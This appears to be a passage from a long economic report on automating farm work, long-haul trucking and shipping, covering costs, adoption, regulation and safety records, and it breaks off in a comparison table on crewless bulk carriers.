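Suppose each robot costs $25,000 a year and removes four-fifths of the milking labour (these figures are invented). A farm with 60 cows spends five hours a day on milking, so one robot saves 1,460 hours a year and pays for itself if labour costs about $17 an hour. A farm with 3,000 cows has five people working in its parlour around the clock. It would need 50 robots, which would cost $1.25 million a year and save about 35,000 hours, so they would pay for themselves only if labour cost nearly $36 an hour. In the adoption condition, most of the cost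 of robotic milking is equipment (E), and little is fixed cost (F) that could be spread over a large herd.

On family farms, the owner often does the milking, so a robot saves no wages, but owners value not having to be in the barn at fixed hours every day. Subsidies, credit and the distance to a repair technician also differ between the regions. The comparison therefore shows that a large herd isn't enough to make robots profitable, but it can't separate the effect of herd size from the effect of wages. Comparing small and large herds within one country would be a better test.

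### Tillage and grain carts without a driver

Tillage, the loosening or turning of soil, is one of the easiest field jobs to do without a driver because there is no crop to damage and the farmer can redo a badly worked strip. AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) describes how the farmer brings the tractor into a field that is already mapped, adjusts the tool and leaves. John Deere (2025) announced the system as an upgrade kit for several of its large tractors and planned to release it that autumn. The kit includes 16 cameras on the cab roof for an all-round view. John Deere (2026) later added a combination ripper and two wide field cultivators to the compatible tools.

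The main appeal of driverless tractors is extra labor at the busiest time of year. In AgWeb's *Faster Tillage, Smarter Spraying*, the Deere manager Michael Porter describes an operator who spends 12 hours a day in the tractor and finishes one or two fields. With the driverless system, he says, that person could haul grain instead and come back to find 60 to 80 percent of the fields done. The estimate comes from the company selling the system, but it shows why a farmer might buy one without planning to dismiss anyone.

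A grain cart is a trailer that a tractor pulls alongside a moving combine harvester so the combine can unload without stopping. The American manufacturer AGCO sells a system called OutRun that does this with nobody in the tractor. The combine's driver calls the cart, which comes alongside. AgWeb's *No More Waiting* explains that the tractor can't cross the field boundaries loaded into the system. Glacier FarmMedia's *OutRun tillage automation system released* (2026) reports that AGCO added tillage this year. Tillage tools can be at most about 55 feet wide because the cameras can't see far enough to the sides for anything wider.

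Deere's rival CNH, which owns Case IH and New Holland, is further behind than some accounts suggest. The grain cart system it launched in 2025 still has an operator in the tractor, as New Holland's *Cart Automation* describes. The system matches the tractor's path and speed to the combine's once they are close together, and the operator drives away to unload the cart when it is full. Pethe's *Don't Worry, Waymo, You Can Still Catch Up* mentions this system and lists grain carts among the farm jobs that already run autonomously. CNH (2025) described its autonomous tillage as still in development. Its other recent products also assist a driver, such as the automatic speed control for cultivators announced in CNH's *AE50 2026*.

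| Product | Maker | Person in the tractor | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tillage kit | Deere | No | On sale, with more tools added in 2026 |
| All corn and soybean work | Deere | No | Goal for 2030 |
| OutRun grain cart | AGCO | No | On sale |
| OutRun tillage | AGCO | No | On sale in 2026 |
| Cart Automation | CNH | Yes | On sale |
| Cultivator speed control | CNH | Yes | On sale |
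| Autonomous tillage | CNH | No | In development in late 2025 |
| R4 robots for high-value crops | CNH | No (there is no cab) | Proof of concept in late 2025 |

### One farm's driverless planting

Sabanto, a small company in Iowa, sells a $70,000 kit that makes an existing tractor driverless. Precision Farming Dealer reports that 200 to 300 of these kits are in use, and that fewer than 50 American farms plant with driverless tractors. One of those farms is Quint Pottinger's, which has about 2,000 acres of corn and soybeans in Kentucky. *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes him as the first in the country, while Precision Farming Dealer describes him only as the first in Kentucky. He still harvests with a driver in the combine.

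*Autonomy Comes to Kentucky Farm* (Miller, 2026) describes how Pottinger planned the work. The tractor would plant at about 3 miles an hour for an average of 16 hours a day. Whoever came from that direction in the morning would check the planter, refuel the tractor and top up the seed. Pottinger would look in at noon, somebody would check again in the evening, and he would check a last time from home at about 11 p.m. An iPad shows him alerts and lets him change settings such as the seed rate. Supervision therefore takes little extra labor, because people already on the farm fit it around other work.

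Pottinger expected planting to take 304 hours. At an assumed $20 an hour, a driver would cost about $6,100 a year, so savings on planting wages alone wouldn't cover the price of the kit even over ten years. A driverless mine truck that runs day and night replaces four or five drivers, whereas a driverless planting tractor replaces one driver for a few weeks. This difference in hours largely explains why driverless tractors arrived later, even though a farm doesn't need its own control room or radio network.

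Pottinger made the switch to a driverless tractor affordable by selling machinery. When every tractor needed a driver, farmers bought wide, fast equipment so each driver could cover more acres. A driverless tractor can be small and slow because no driver is paid by the hour. Precision Farming Dealer reports that he spent about $200,000 on a small tractor, a planter and the kit, and that the equipment they replaced had cost $750,000. Miller's figures for the same set-up add up to $280,000, which would still be a large reduction.

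Pottinger's hourly figures are less persuasive. He estimated that planting used to cost $2,800 an hour and now costs $828. At seven acres an hour, the new cost is about $118 an acre. The old pair of 40-foot planters would match that cost per acre if they covered 24 acres an hour between them, and just one of them could do that at 5 miles an hour without stopping. The saving comes from tying up less money in machines, and it depends on having enough good planting days for a slow machine to finish.

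Public roads are the main obstacle, because the tractor can't legally drive itself on them. Pottinger gave up some land and kept other fields he might otherwise have dropped, because he could reach them by private tracks. He now has to move the tractor by road only three or four times. A farmer whose fields are scattered along a highway would need a driver much more often.

### Lettuce and strawberries

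Labour accounts for much more of the cost of fresh produce than of corn. Pethe, who is working with a growers' association on automating the iceberg lettuce harvest, says hand harvesting makes up more than half the cost of getting a bagged salad to the customer. Yet lettuce was not among the first crops to be automated, so labour's share of cost does not determine the order of adoption.

Machines harvest well when they can cut everything at once, so growers can mow baby salad leaves by machine but still send people to harvest iceberg lettuce. Those workers have to choose heads that are firm enough, cut each stem at the right height and trim off the outer leaves. A strawberry plant carries ripe fruit, unripe fruit and flowers at the same time, so pickers return every few days for months. They have to find ripe berries under the leaves and remove them without bruising them.

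Mistakes are also expensive and can't be undone. Suppose picking costs 40 percent of the value of the fruit. Even a free robot would leave the grower worse off than hiring a crew if it bruised or missed more than 40 percent of the fruit the crew would have sold. If the robot cost half as much as the crew, the limit would be 20 percent. Slow robots are harder to justify because ripe fruit has to be picked quickly, so the grower must buy more machines, which then stand idle for much of the year. Pethe recalls months of field testing with little progress on a system for spraying individual weeds, even though it didn't have to pick anything up.

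Growers can sometimes make the task easier by changing the plant. In the 1960s, Californian growers switched to machine harvesting of tomatoes for canning and sauce after plant breeders developed a tougher tomato that ripened all at once. Slight squashing didn't matter for tomatoes that would be made into sauce. Growers have much less room for such compromises with strawberries sold fresh in clear plastic boxes.

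### What happened when farm labour became scarce

The tomato harvester spread just after American farms lost a large part of their workforce. At its peak, the bracero programme brought almost half a million Mexican workers a year to the United States for seasonal farm jobs. The US government ended it on the last day of 1964, mainly in the hope of raising wages and employment for American farm workers.

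Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether it worked. They collected records of bracero employment from government archives and measured each state's exposure by the Mexican share of its seasonal farm workforce in 1955. That share was above 20 percent in six states, including California and Texas. They compared how wages and employment changed in more and less exposed states.

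Their model gives three predictions for a state where braceros made up 30 percent of the workforce:

- If farmers change nothing, wages rise by about 12 percent (0.4 × 0.3).
- If farmers can buy more of the equipment they already use, wages rise by about 3 percent (0.1 × 0.3).
- If some farms already use a labour-saving method and others can switch to it, wages don't rise at all.

In the last case, farms that switch need fewer workers, which offsets the loss of braceros. The data ruled out the wage rise predicted if farms did not switch, and were consistent with no effect on wages or employment. Clemens and colleagues describe less labour-intensive technology and changes in crop mix as important ways farms adjusted.

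This is good evidence that removing workers did not raise wages as its supporters expected. It is weaker evidence about machines, since Clemens and colleagues call their evidence on technology suggestive. The timing is also less clear-cut, because the government had already made braceros much more expensive from 1962, and some farmers may have adjusted early. More importantly for lettuce, their definition of technical advance includes adopting a machine that already exists. Where no such machine exists, the model predicts that farmers grow less of the crop. Scarce labour can therefore lead farmers to buy existing harvesters sooner without speeding up the invention of new ones.

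Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu studied an earlier loss of workers, after the Mississippi flood of 1927. Many Black residents left the flooded counties and did not return. Hornbeck and Naidu compared these counties with similar nearby counties that stayed dry, and found that landowners in the flooded counties later farmed with more capital. The landowners had tried to stop people from leaving, which suggests that they preferred cheap labour to machines when they could get it. Local wages did not determine where the river broke through, which weakens the objection that mechanisation drove the workers away. But floods also ruin buildings and kill draught animals, and losing a team of mules gives a farmer another reason to buy a tractor.

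Horses and tractors worked side by side on American farms for about half a century, according to the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, whom Clemens and colleagues cite. In 2014 Manuelli and Seshadri showed that a simple model, in which farmers choose the cheaper method each year, could reproduce the slow change from horses to tractors between 1910 and 1960. Early tractors were poor, and in the model horses, which need more labour, remained competitive until wages rose. Like David's account of the reaper, the model explains a long delay without assuming that farmers were uninformed, but it doesn't prove that wages caused the delay.

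Daniel Gross, another economist, found that tractors first spread quickly among growers of wheat and other small grains, who used them to pull ploughs and harvesting machines. Corn and cotton growers had less use for tractors until the 1920s, when manufacturers built general-purpose models that could also weed between rows of plants. This evidence favours task structure as the explanation, though crops also differ by region, farm size and wage level. Driverless tractors are following a similar path, with the big manufacturers selling them for tillage while driverless planting is still rare.

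### California's rule on operators

California, which grows most of America's lettuce and strawberries, has the strictest known limit on driverless tractors. A workplace safety rule from the 1970s requires self-propelled farm equipment to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" whenever it moves under its own power. Agri-Pulse reports that the rule was meant to prevent rollovers and stop drivers from jumping off moving tractors. An operator may stand elsewhere on the machine if it goes no faster than 2 miles an hour and the controls are within 10 feet. A slow harvesting machine with a crew aboard might meet those conditions, so the rule probably isn't the main reason people still pick lettuce by hand, though it does prevent growers from saving the operator's wage.

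The state's safety standards board has twice refused to change the rule. It rejected a petition in 2019, after the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, found very little research on the safety of such equipment. Monarch Tractor, a California manufacturer, filed another petition in December 2021, and the board rejected it by one vote in June 2022, according to Precision Farming Dealer. The board told its staff to follow the results of a trial Monarch was running under a temporary exemption. The Mendocino Voice (2026) found in state records that Monarch laid off 97 workers in November 2025.

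Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the state's advisory committee, says Monarch's collapse made no difference because the evidence was already impossible to collect. Unions wanted data from Californian farms, but the rule prohibits the work that would produce it. Trials under exemptions can produce this data, but they are slow and apply to one company at a time. Evidence from other states could also help, although a cornfield in Iowa has far fewer people in it than a Californian vineyard at harvest.

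Agri-Pulse reports that a Cal/OSHA memo makes an exception for driverless machines when no workers are in the danger zone. Angela Godwin, the agricultural commissioner of Mendocino County, thinks this covers six robots that treat 200 acres of organic vines with ultraviolet light at night, but Cal/OSHA has not confirmed her reading. A person in the field still controls those robots.

The advisory committee met three times, most recently in August 2025. Staff then set out four options:

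- allow only light, slow machines near people;
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing;
- approve each machine before sale and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses;
- make no new rule for now.

Farm groups called the plan too cautious. Miiller warned that approving every model would overwhelm the agency, and worker advocates asked for better data first. The operator requirement was still in force as of 31 August 2026, because the board had not given formal notice of a new rule or put the subject on any of that year's agendas.

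### Injuries that nobody counts

California's committee found almost no data on injuries involving autonomous tractors, in the state or abroad. According to Agri-Pulse, the main reason is that accident reports generally don't separate autonomous tractors from ordinary ones. Shutske notes in *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines* that officials only recently changed the American system for classifying workplace injuries so that it can identify farm robots.

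Better codes will help only if somebody files a report. That would usually be the employer, but the federal survey of workplace injuries leaves out farms with fewer than 11 employees, and Pottinger has two employees. Mendocino County keeps no list of the machines at work there, so Godwin learns about new ones from growers, field days and public announcements. Manufacturers are better placed to report because they receive data from their machines, but requiring companies to report near misses is still only a proposed option in California.

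The lack of reported injuries is therefore weak evidence of safety. If 300 driverless tractors each worked 1,000 hours a year, they would cause about 70 injuries a year at the rate Pascoe and colleagues found for manual mine trucks, and people would probably notice. They would cause about two a year at the rate for driverless trucks, and the federal survey would miss both if they happened on small farms.

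Shutske argues that hours without an injury are only a start, because a tractor that has never had a person in its path has not been tested on whether it would stop for one. He proposes that companies pool anonymous records of what their machines encountered and how the safety systems responded, grouped by job and type of sensor. Those records should cover times when people refill or repair a machine. On Pottinger's farm, one person may be pouring seed into the planter while another holds the iPad that can restart the tractor. In Western Australia, workers were nearly injured when driverless trucks they were about to board moved off.

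## Driverless long-haul trucks

Long-haul trucks carry freight between cities, usually with one driver each. A haulage company can't keep the public off the road as a mine can, and a loaded truck at 65 miles an hour needs more than 500 feet to stop. Interstate highways are in most respects simpler for software than the city streets where robotaxis already work, because traffic on each side moves in one direction, junctions are far apart and pedestrians are rare. But in the summer of 2026, the American developers Aurora and Kodiak had only about 40 trucks hauling freight with nobody in the cab, and most of those worked in an oilfield.

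### The cost of a truck-mile

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the trucking industry's research organisation, collects carriers' operating costs every year. ATRI (2026) put the average for 2025 at $2.336 a mile, the highest it has recorded. FleetOwner's *Trucking operational costs hit record $2.336 per mile, ATRI reports* breaks this figure into its components.

| Cost | Dollars per mile | Share of total |
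|---|---|---|
| Driver wages | 0.818 | 35% |
| Driver benefits | 0.210 | 9% |
| Fuel | 0.482 | 21% |
| Trucks and trailers | 0.404 | 17% |
| Repair and maintenance | 0.215 | 9% |
| Insurance premiums | 0.106 | 5% |
| Tyres | 0.050 | 2% |
| Tolls | 0.043 | 2% |
| Permits and licences | 0.008 | Under 1% |

The driver therefore accounts for $1.028 a mile, or 44 percent of the total. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) reports that the average truck covered 85,991 miles in 2025. At that mileage, removing the driver would save about $88,400 a year, far less than a mine saves on each truck.

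Aurora's asking price is the closest public guide to what equipment and supervision cost on the highway. The company wants to charge more than $0.85 a mile for its driving system and related services on trucks that the carrier owns, as 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026) reports. At exactly $0.85, the carrier would keep 17.8 cents of the $1.028, which is 7.6 percent of its total cost, or about $15,300 per truck per year. It would keep less if it had to pay extra for a truck with sensors and backup brakes. A saving of that size would still attract carriers, since truckload companies had operating margins below 1 percent in 2025.

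Aurora's price is weak evidence of its own costs, and supervision could be a large part of them. Suppose one remote assistant looks after ten trucks, five people share the post around the clock, and each costs $80,000 a year (these figures are invented). Supervision then costs $40,000 per truck a year, or 47 cents a mile at average mileage. If the assistant can look after 30 trucks, the cost falls to about 16 cents a mile. For trucks that often need help, supervision could offset much of the saving on the driver's wage.

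Accidents could also cancel the carrier's saving. ATRI found that fleets with more than 1,000 trucks paid 16.6 cents a mile for accident-related costs: 7.6 cents in insurance premiums, 5.4 cents in losses they covered themselves and 3.6 cents in litigation. If automation doubled that total and the carrier had to pay, only about one cent of the 17.8-cent saving would be left. Plaintiffs already demand more from large fleets because those fleets have more money, and a technology company with a billion dollars in the bank would be at least as attractive a target. If the trucks crashed half as often and these costs fell in proportion, the saving would grow by about eight cents a mile.

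*The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026) reports that businesses complain of an acute shortage of drivers, but ATRI's data show little sign of one. Carriers were not bidding up wages to get drivers in 2025. Driver wages rose more slowly than prices, and carriers left an average of 10 percent of their trucks without a driver as they cut capacity in a weak freight market. They still have good reason to want lower driving costs.

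### Beyond the 11-hour limit

Federal rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before taking ten hours off. Aurora's route from Fort Worth to Phoenix is about 1,000 miles and takes more than 15 hours to drive, so a lone driver needs at least 25 hours with the required break. A driverless truck needs about 15 hours plus stops for fuel and inspection. It could make three trips in the 50 hours that a lone driver needs for two.

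The limit on hours applies to the driver, so a carrier can already keep a truck moving by putting two drivers in the cab or changing drivers along the way. For this freight, automation saves wages but little time. The limit also matters much less on short routes such as Dallas to Houston, which is about 240 miles, because one driver can go there and back in a day.

Even where drivers work alone, the 11-hour rule explains only part of the possible gain. Aurora's busiest truck covered nearly 18,000 miles in one month, according to the *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call*. That is about 600 miles a day, or ten hours at 60 miles an hour. One person could legally drive that far on any single day, though weekly limits would rule it out for a whole month. But the average American truck covers only about 7,200 miles a month, far below what the law allows. Much of the difference must come from waiting for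 loads, days off and weak demand, and removing the driver fixes only some of that.

Running a truck for more hours a day spreads its cost over more miles. If half the 40 cents a mile for trucks and trailers depends on their age rather than the distance they cover, doubling the mileage would save another 10 cents a mile. That would raise the carrier's saving at Aurora's target price from about 18 cents a mile to about 28.

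Aurora is counting on very high mileage. It expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year under its current model, in which it runs the trucks itself and charges upwards of $2 a mile. At $2, each truck would have to cover 200,000 paid miles a year, more than twice the industry average. The whole fleet would need to average nearly as many miles a month as the busiest truck drove in that one month.

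### People at the ends, software on the highway

In the hub-to-hub model, a local driver takes a loaded trailer from a warehouse to a yard beside the highway. Staff there inspect it and couple it to a driverless tractor, which takes it to another yard hundreds of miles away. A second local driver makes the delivery. The driverless tractor doesn't go to loading docks or through crowded streets, so its operating domain can be limited to a few highways and the roads connecting them to the yards.

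In *Driverless?* (2018), Steve Viscelli, a sociologist and former truck driver, considered this the most likely way for automation to spread. He estimated that 294,000 long-distance jobs were at risk and warned that the new local jobs could pay badly. In *Truck-Driving Jobs* (2020), the economists Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 jobs were at risk, well below the millions in some press accounts. They noted that many truck drivers work locally, and that drivers also inspect vehicles, secure loads and deal with customers.

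Aniruddh Mohan and Parth Vaishnav (2022) counted hours instead of jobs in *Impact of automation on long haul trucking operator-hours in the United States*. Using a federal survey of shipments, they estimated that the hub-to-hub model could affect up to 94 percent of long-haul driving hours if the trucks worked everywhere and in all weather, but only about 10 percent if they were limited to southern states.

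Operators have so far stayed close to the southern case, with very few trucks. Aurora had 25 in July 2026, most of them with a person in the cab. If each truck covered 200,000 miles a year, the fleet would do the work of about 60 average trucks, whereas the earlier estimates involved hundreds of thousands of jobs.

The division between highway and local driving is less strict in practice than the model suggests. Kodiak's software drives the surface streets at both ends of its Dallas–Houston route as well as the interstate, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). One reason to do this is the cost of changing drivers. If each handover added $40 in local labour, two would add $80 to a trip, and a route saving 17.8 cents a mile would have to be at least 450 miles long to recover that. Dallas–Houston would lose about $37 a trip, while Fort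 Worth–Phoenix would gain about $98. A short route therefore needs either very cheap handovers or software that can also drive the local streets.

### Aurora's highway trucks

Aurora started commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston around the beginning of May 2025. The first trucks had nobody in the cab, but after a couple of weeks an observer began riding along at the request of Paccar, which makes Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks. Trucking Dive attributes the request to Paccar's concern over prototype parts. A driverless truck needs backup steering and brakes that a conventional truck doesn't have, and a manufacturer may not want to rely on early versions of them.

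Aurora kept calling these trips driverless because the observer didn't drive. The trips can provide evidence about the software if Aurora also discloses how often an observer took over, but not about the wage saving, because somebody still has to sit in the truck for the whole trip. Both companies' published totals are easier to interpret when sorted by who was in the cab.

| Operation | In the cab | Amount reported |
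|---|---|---|
| Aurora, first weeks of May 2025 | Nobody | No separate total |
| Aurora on Paccar trucks, from mid-May 2025 | Observer | Most of 250,000 miles |
| Aurora on International trucks, from mid-2026 | Nobody | "A handful" of trucks in July 2026 |
| Kodiak in the oilfield, from December 2024 | Nobody | About 58,000 hours by September 2026 |
| Kodiak, Dallas–Houston, from 2019 | Safety driver or observer | More than 3.5 million miles |

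Aurora extended its operating domain in steps. It added night driving in the summer of 2025 and a route from Fort Worth to El Paso that autumn. FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso* reports that Aurora was then still testing the trucks in rain and heavy wind, and expected to finish with a software release in January 2026. *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* describes ten routes across Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, with driving at night and in fog. By mid-2026 Aurora's total had reached nearly 440,000 miles, still mostly with an observer.

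Aurora's fleet grew more slowly than its network. Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* reports that Aurora had five trucks in October 2025 and planned to have ten by the end of the year and hundreds by the end of 2026. To run without observers, Aurora bought trucks from another manufacturer, International, and had a contractor install its system. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes new hardware that is designed to last a million miles and that Aurora expects to cost less than half as much as the old hardware.

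Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* reports that Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, told analysts at the end of July 2026 that 25 trucks were operating and that there would be "a couple of hundred" by the end of the year. To meet that target, Aurora had to add about 175 trucks in five months, after adding about 20 in the previous nine. The deadline had not passed in early December, but Aurora's sales forecast suggests that most of the trucks would arrive very late. The company expected $8 million in revenue for the fourth quarter, while 200 trucks working at the planned rate would bring in $20 million. The forecast is therefore equivalent to an average of about 80 trucks working at that rate over the quarter.

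Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter of 2026 on revenue of $2 million, and spent $211 million on research and development. Investors are therefore paying for nearly all of the current service. Customers have committed mainly to later purchases. Hirschbach Motor Lines, for example, signed a memorandum of understanding to add 500 trucks with Aurora's system in 2027 and 2028.

Truck manufacturers are moving at different speeds. Volvo plans to start driverless operations with factory-built trucks in the first quarter of 2027, while Paccar said in July 2026 that it did not yet plan to take people out of the cab. PlusAI, a developer, is also aiming for 2027, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *PlusAI Going Public to Fund Autonomous Truck Launch* (2026). Factory production should make each truck cheaper, but developers have to convert trucks in small batches until manufacturers are satisfied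 with the backup parts.

### Kodiak's start in the oilfield

Kodiak first removed the driver on private roads in the Permian Basin of west Texas and New Mexico, where conditions are much more like a mine's than a highway's. Since December 2024 its system has driven trucks there at low speed, carrying sand for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies oil and gas wells. Atlas owns the trucks and pays Kodiak for the driving.

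Heavy Duty Trucking reported ten driverless trucks there in late 2025. By the end of June 2026, Kodiak had fitted its system to 35 Atlas trucks, which had worked more than 40,000 paid hours. Three months later it had 37 customer trucks and about 58,000 hours, according to 中财网's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026). The increase of about 18,000 hours averages roughly five and a half hours per truck per day. Some trucks may have been waiting for work or repairs, but so far the fleet is far from running around the clock.

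In August 2026, Kodiak began daily practice runs between Dallas and Houston, the route it chose for its first driverless highway service. The trucks used the hardware and software intended for that service but still had a human observer on board. Kodiak says they have completed deliveries without the observer taking control. Before it removes the observer, it wants to finish a safety case, which sets out the claims that must be true for the truck to be safe on that route and the evidence for each. Engineers use simulations to search for dangerous situations, and test tracks for situations too risky or rare to try in traffic.

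Kodiak rated its safety case 93 percent ready at the end of August and 99 percent ready at the end of October. The percentage measures how much of the planned work the company has done. It is not a probability of safety, because the last few claims may be the hardest to support. IKEA is to be the first customer. On 1 December, *Inside Kodiak AI's push toward driverless long-haul freight* (Fisher, 2026) described the highway debut, which Kodiak had promised by the end of the year, as still to come.

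Kodiak's revenue is small but growing. It was $3 million in the third quarter, nearly four times the figure a year earlier, and most of the increase came from recurring charges for driving (Wallace, 2026, *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). At that stage, Kodiak had a paying driverless business on private roads but not yet on highways.

Chinese developers have put more effort into convoys. In a design Pony.ai presented in 2025, a person rides in the lead truck and four driverless trucks follow. One wage covers five trucks, and somebody is nearby when one breaks down. The convoy needs enough freight to fill all five trucks at once, so it suits ports and large factories better than scattered customers. Other Chinese companies, such as Inceptio, sold systems that steer on the highway while a driver stays at the wheel. By 2025, China's lead in driverless mine trucks had therefore not carried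 over to driverless trucks on public highways.

### State and federal rules

American states decide who may drive on their roads, while the federal government regulates vehicle design and interstate trucking. This division helped Texas attract the first highway services. The state has allowed driverless vehicles since 2017, and it has long, busy freight routes within its borders. A law passed in 2025 requires companies to get state authorisation before they operate commercially without a person aboard.

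California did not allow tests of heavy autonomous trucks until 2026. Aurora and Kodiak received the first test permits in August (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*; Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to have the new rules repealed (Lockridge, 2026). The permits also matter economically, because without access to California, a driverless truck from Texas has to stop short of the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach.

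Some federal rules assume that a person is in the truck. When a truck breaks down on a highway, for example, the driver must put out warning triangles or similar devices within ten minutes. Regulators refused in 2024 to let Aurora use flashing lights on the cab instead, then granted a temporary waiver in October 2025. In October 2026 the Department of Transportation published a plan for moving automated vehicles, including trucks, from limited use towards wider deployment (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*). Federal regulators also require developers to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, which creates a kind of public record that doesn't exist for driverless farm tractors.

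### Crashes and near-empty records

The best-documented crash of an autonomous truck on an American highway happened in April 2022, before any of these services began. A truck run by TuSimple, a developer that later closed its American business, swerved left on Interstate 10 near Tucson and hit a concrete barrier. The safety driver and engineer aboard were not hurt. The Wall Street Journal, citing an internal company document, reported that when they switched the system back on, it carried out a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old.

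TuSimple blamed human error, because the crew had not restarted the system properly. Outside engineers objected that a truck should never act on a command that old, whatever its crew does, and federal regulators opened an investigation. The objection is convincing, since a safe design has to allow for operators' ordinary mistakes. Trucks in Australian mines have also moved unexpectedly when a stopped system restarted. On a highway, people in nearby cars have no screen showing which way the truck is about to go.

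*Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles* reports that, by Aurora's own account, its trucks later drove 250,000 miles without an incident. Developers commonly leave out collisions that other drivers cause, so a cautious reading is only that its trucks caused no collisions.

If at-fault collisions happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for λ gives the upper limit on the rate at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3 ÷ n. For 250,000 miles without an at-fault collision, the limit is 12 collisions per million miles. At any higher rate, a truck would have had less than a 5 percent chance of such a clean record, but any lower rate remains possible. A clean record over 440,000 miles would lower the limit only to about 7.

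Human drivers do much better than either limit. In federal data for 2022, about 5,800 large trucks were involved in fatal crashes over roughly 330 billion miles, or about 1.8 per 100 million miles. The limit from Aurora's 250,000 miles is 1,200 at-fault collisions per 100 million miles. The federal figure counts only fatal crashes, but Aurora's limit also applies to fatal crashes alone. Aurora's record is therefore too short to rule out a fatal crash rate more than 600 times that of human drivers.

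Human drivers would very probably have produced the same record. At their rate, the expected number of fatal crashes in 250,000 miles is 0.0045, so the chance of having none is more than 99 percent. Large trucks are involved in roughly 1.5 police-reported crashes of any severity per million miles. Even at that higher rate, human drivers would have about a two-in-three chance of driving 250,000 miles without a crash.

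A fleet would need to drive about 166 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its fatal crash rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Aurora's planned 200 trucks would take about four years to cover that distance at 200,000 miles each per year, and a single fatal crash would raise the requirement to more than 260 million miles. The true requirement is probably higher, because the human rate covers all kinds of road, while Aurora uses mostly interstates, which are safer than average. Human drivers are also improving. ATRI reports that the fatal crash rate for heavy trucks was 13.9 percent lower in 2024 than in 2019.

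Less serious events provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. Hard braking, lane departures and moments when an observer had to take control can reveal a problem within thousands of miles, if the developer publishes them and they predict crashes. Kodiak's 3.5 million miles between Dallas and Houston are a much larger sample than Aurora's, but a safety driver could prevent a collision that the software would have caused. Miles driven with older software on a Paccar truck are also only indirect evidence about a new release on an International truck with different sensors and nobody in the cab.

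## Ships without crews

Ships have followed plotted courses automatically for decades, but steering is only part of a crew's work. The crew accounts for only a small part of a large ship's cost. Some merchant ships in Japan and Norway can now navigate by themselves, but they still have people aboard. Most vessels that sail with nobody aboard are small craft that survey the seabed or serve navies.

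### What the crew does besides steering

In *Identification of a task based implementation path for unmanned autonomous ships*, Kooij and Hekkenberg (2021) note that a ship's crew does much more than navigate, unlike the people who operate cars or aircraft. Most ships' engines need engineers on board. Other crew members check the cargo, refasten it when vibration loosens the lashings, and moor the ship in port. The crew must also fight fires and make emergency repairs at sea, because outside help may be days away.

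*A task-based analysis of the economic viability of low-manned and unmanned cargo* (Kooij, Kana and Hekkenberg, 2021) calculates what each of these jobs is worth. It studies a ship that carries up to 750 standard containers between Belfast and Antwerp with 11 people aboard. It divides the crew's work into ten groups of tasks, then calculates the smallest crew that could do the remaining work after each step of automation.

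| Work the crew no longer does | People still aboard | Saving in crew pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | None |
| Navigation in open water | 9 | 6% |
| Also mooring, deck upkeep, port watch, paperwork and securing cargo | 3 | 48% |
| Also navigation near shore and refuelling | 2 | 67% |
| Also engine maintenance | 0 | 100% |

Automating navigation in open water, the part that looks easiest, saves only €67,200 a year, which is what the owner pays for the two deck boys, the lowest-paid people aboard. The ship still needs its officers to bring it into port, so the owner still pays their wages.

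The whole crew costs about €1.17 million a year, or 17 percent of the costs in the study, which exclude port fees and cargo handling. In American trucking, the driver accounts for 44 percent of costs.

### An unmanned bulk carrier

Crew costs are an even smaller share on a larger ship. *Analyzing the economic benefit of unmanned autonomous ships* (Kretschmann, Burmeister and Jahn, 2017) compared a conventional bulk carrier, which carries loose cargo such as ore or grain, with an unmanned one. *Quantitative assessment* (Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report from the same European research project, gives the detailed calculation. Its conventional ship is 230 metres long, has a crew of about 20 and can load nearly 79,000 tonnes of cargo, fuel and stores. The ship costs $158 million over 25 years, with future costs discounted at 8 percent a year. Fuel and port calls make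 up 62 percent of this and the crew about 7 percent.

Removing the crew saves about $945,000 a year, but creates several new costs:

- A shore control centre with 169 employees monitors 90 ships, at a cost of about $116,000 a year per ship in pay.
- Mechanics board the ship in port to do the maintenance that engineers would have done at sea, for about $135,000 a year.
- Each port call costs 20 percent more, because a temporary crew has to come aboard and bring the ship in.
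- The ship costs 10 percent more to build, mainly because it needs new sensors and duplicate machinery. If an engine or the steering fails in mid-ocean, nobody is there to repair it.

The crew saving is worth $10.5 million when discounted over 25 years, but these new costs reduce that to $1.1 million. Without a deckhouse, cabins and a galley, the ship is also lighter, has less wind resistance and uses less electricity, and the fuel this saves raises the total gain to $7 million.

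The 2017 paper uses different figures and finds smaller effects. *Costs and Benefits of Autonomous Shipping*, a 2021 literature review, gives results for three sets of assumptions, which match three of the cases in the earlier report.

| Unmanned ship compared with the crewed one, over 25 years | 2015 report | 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
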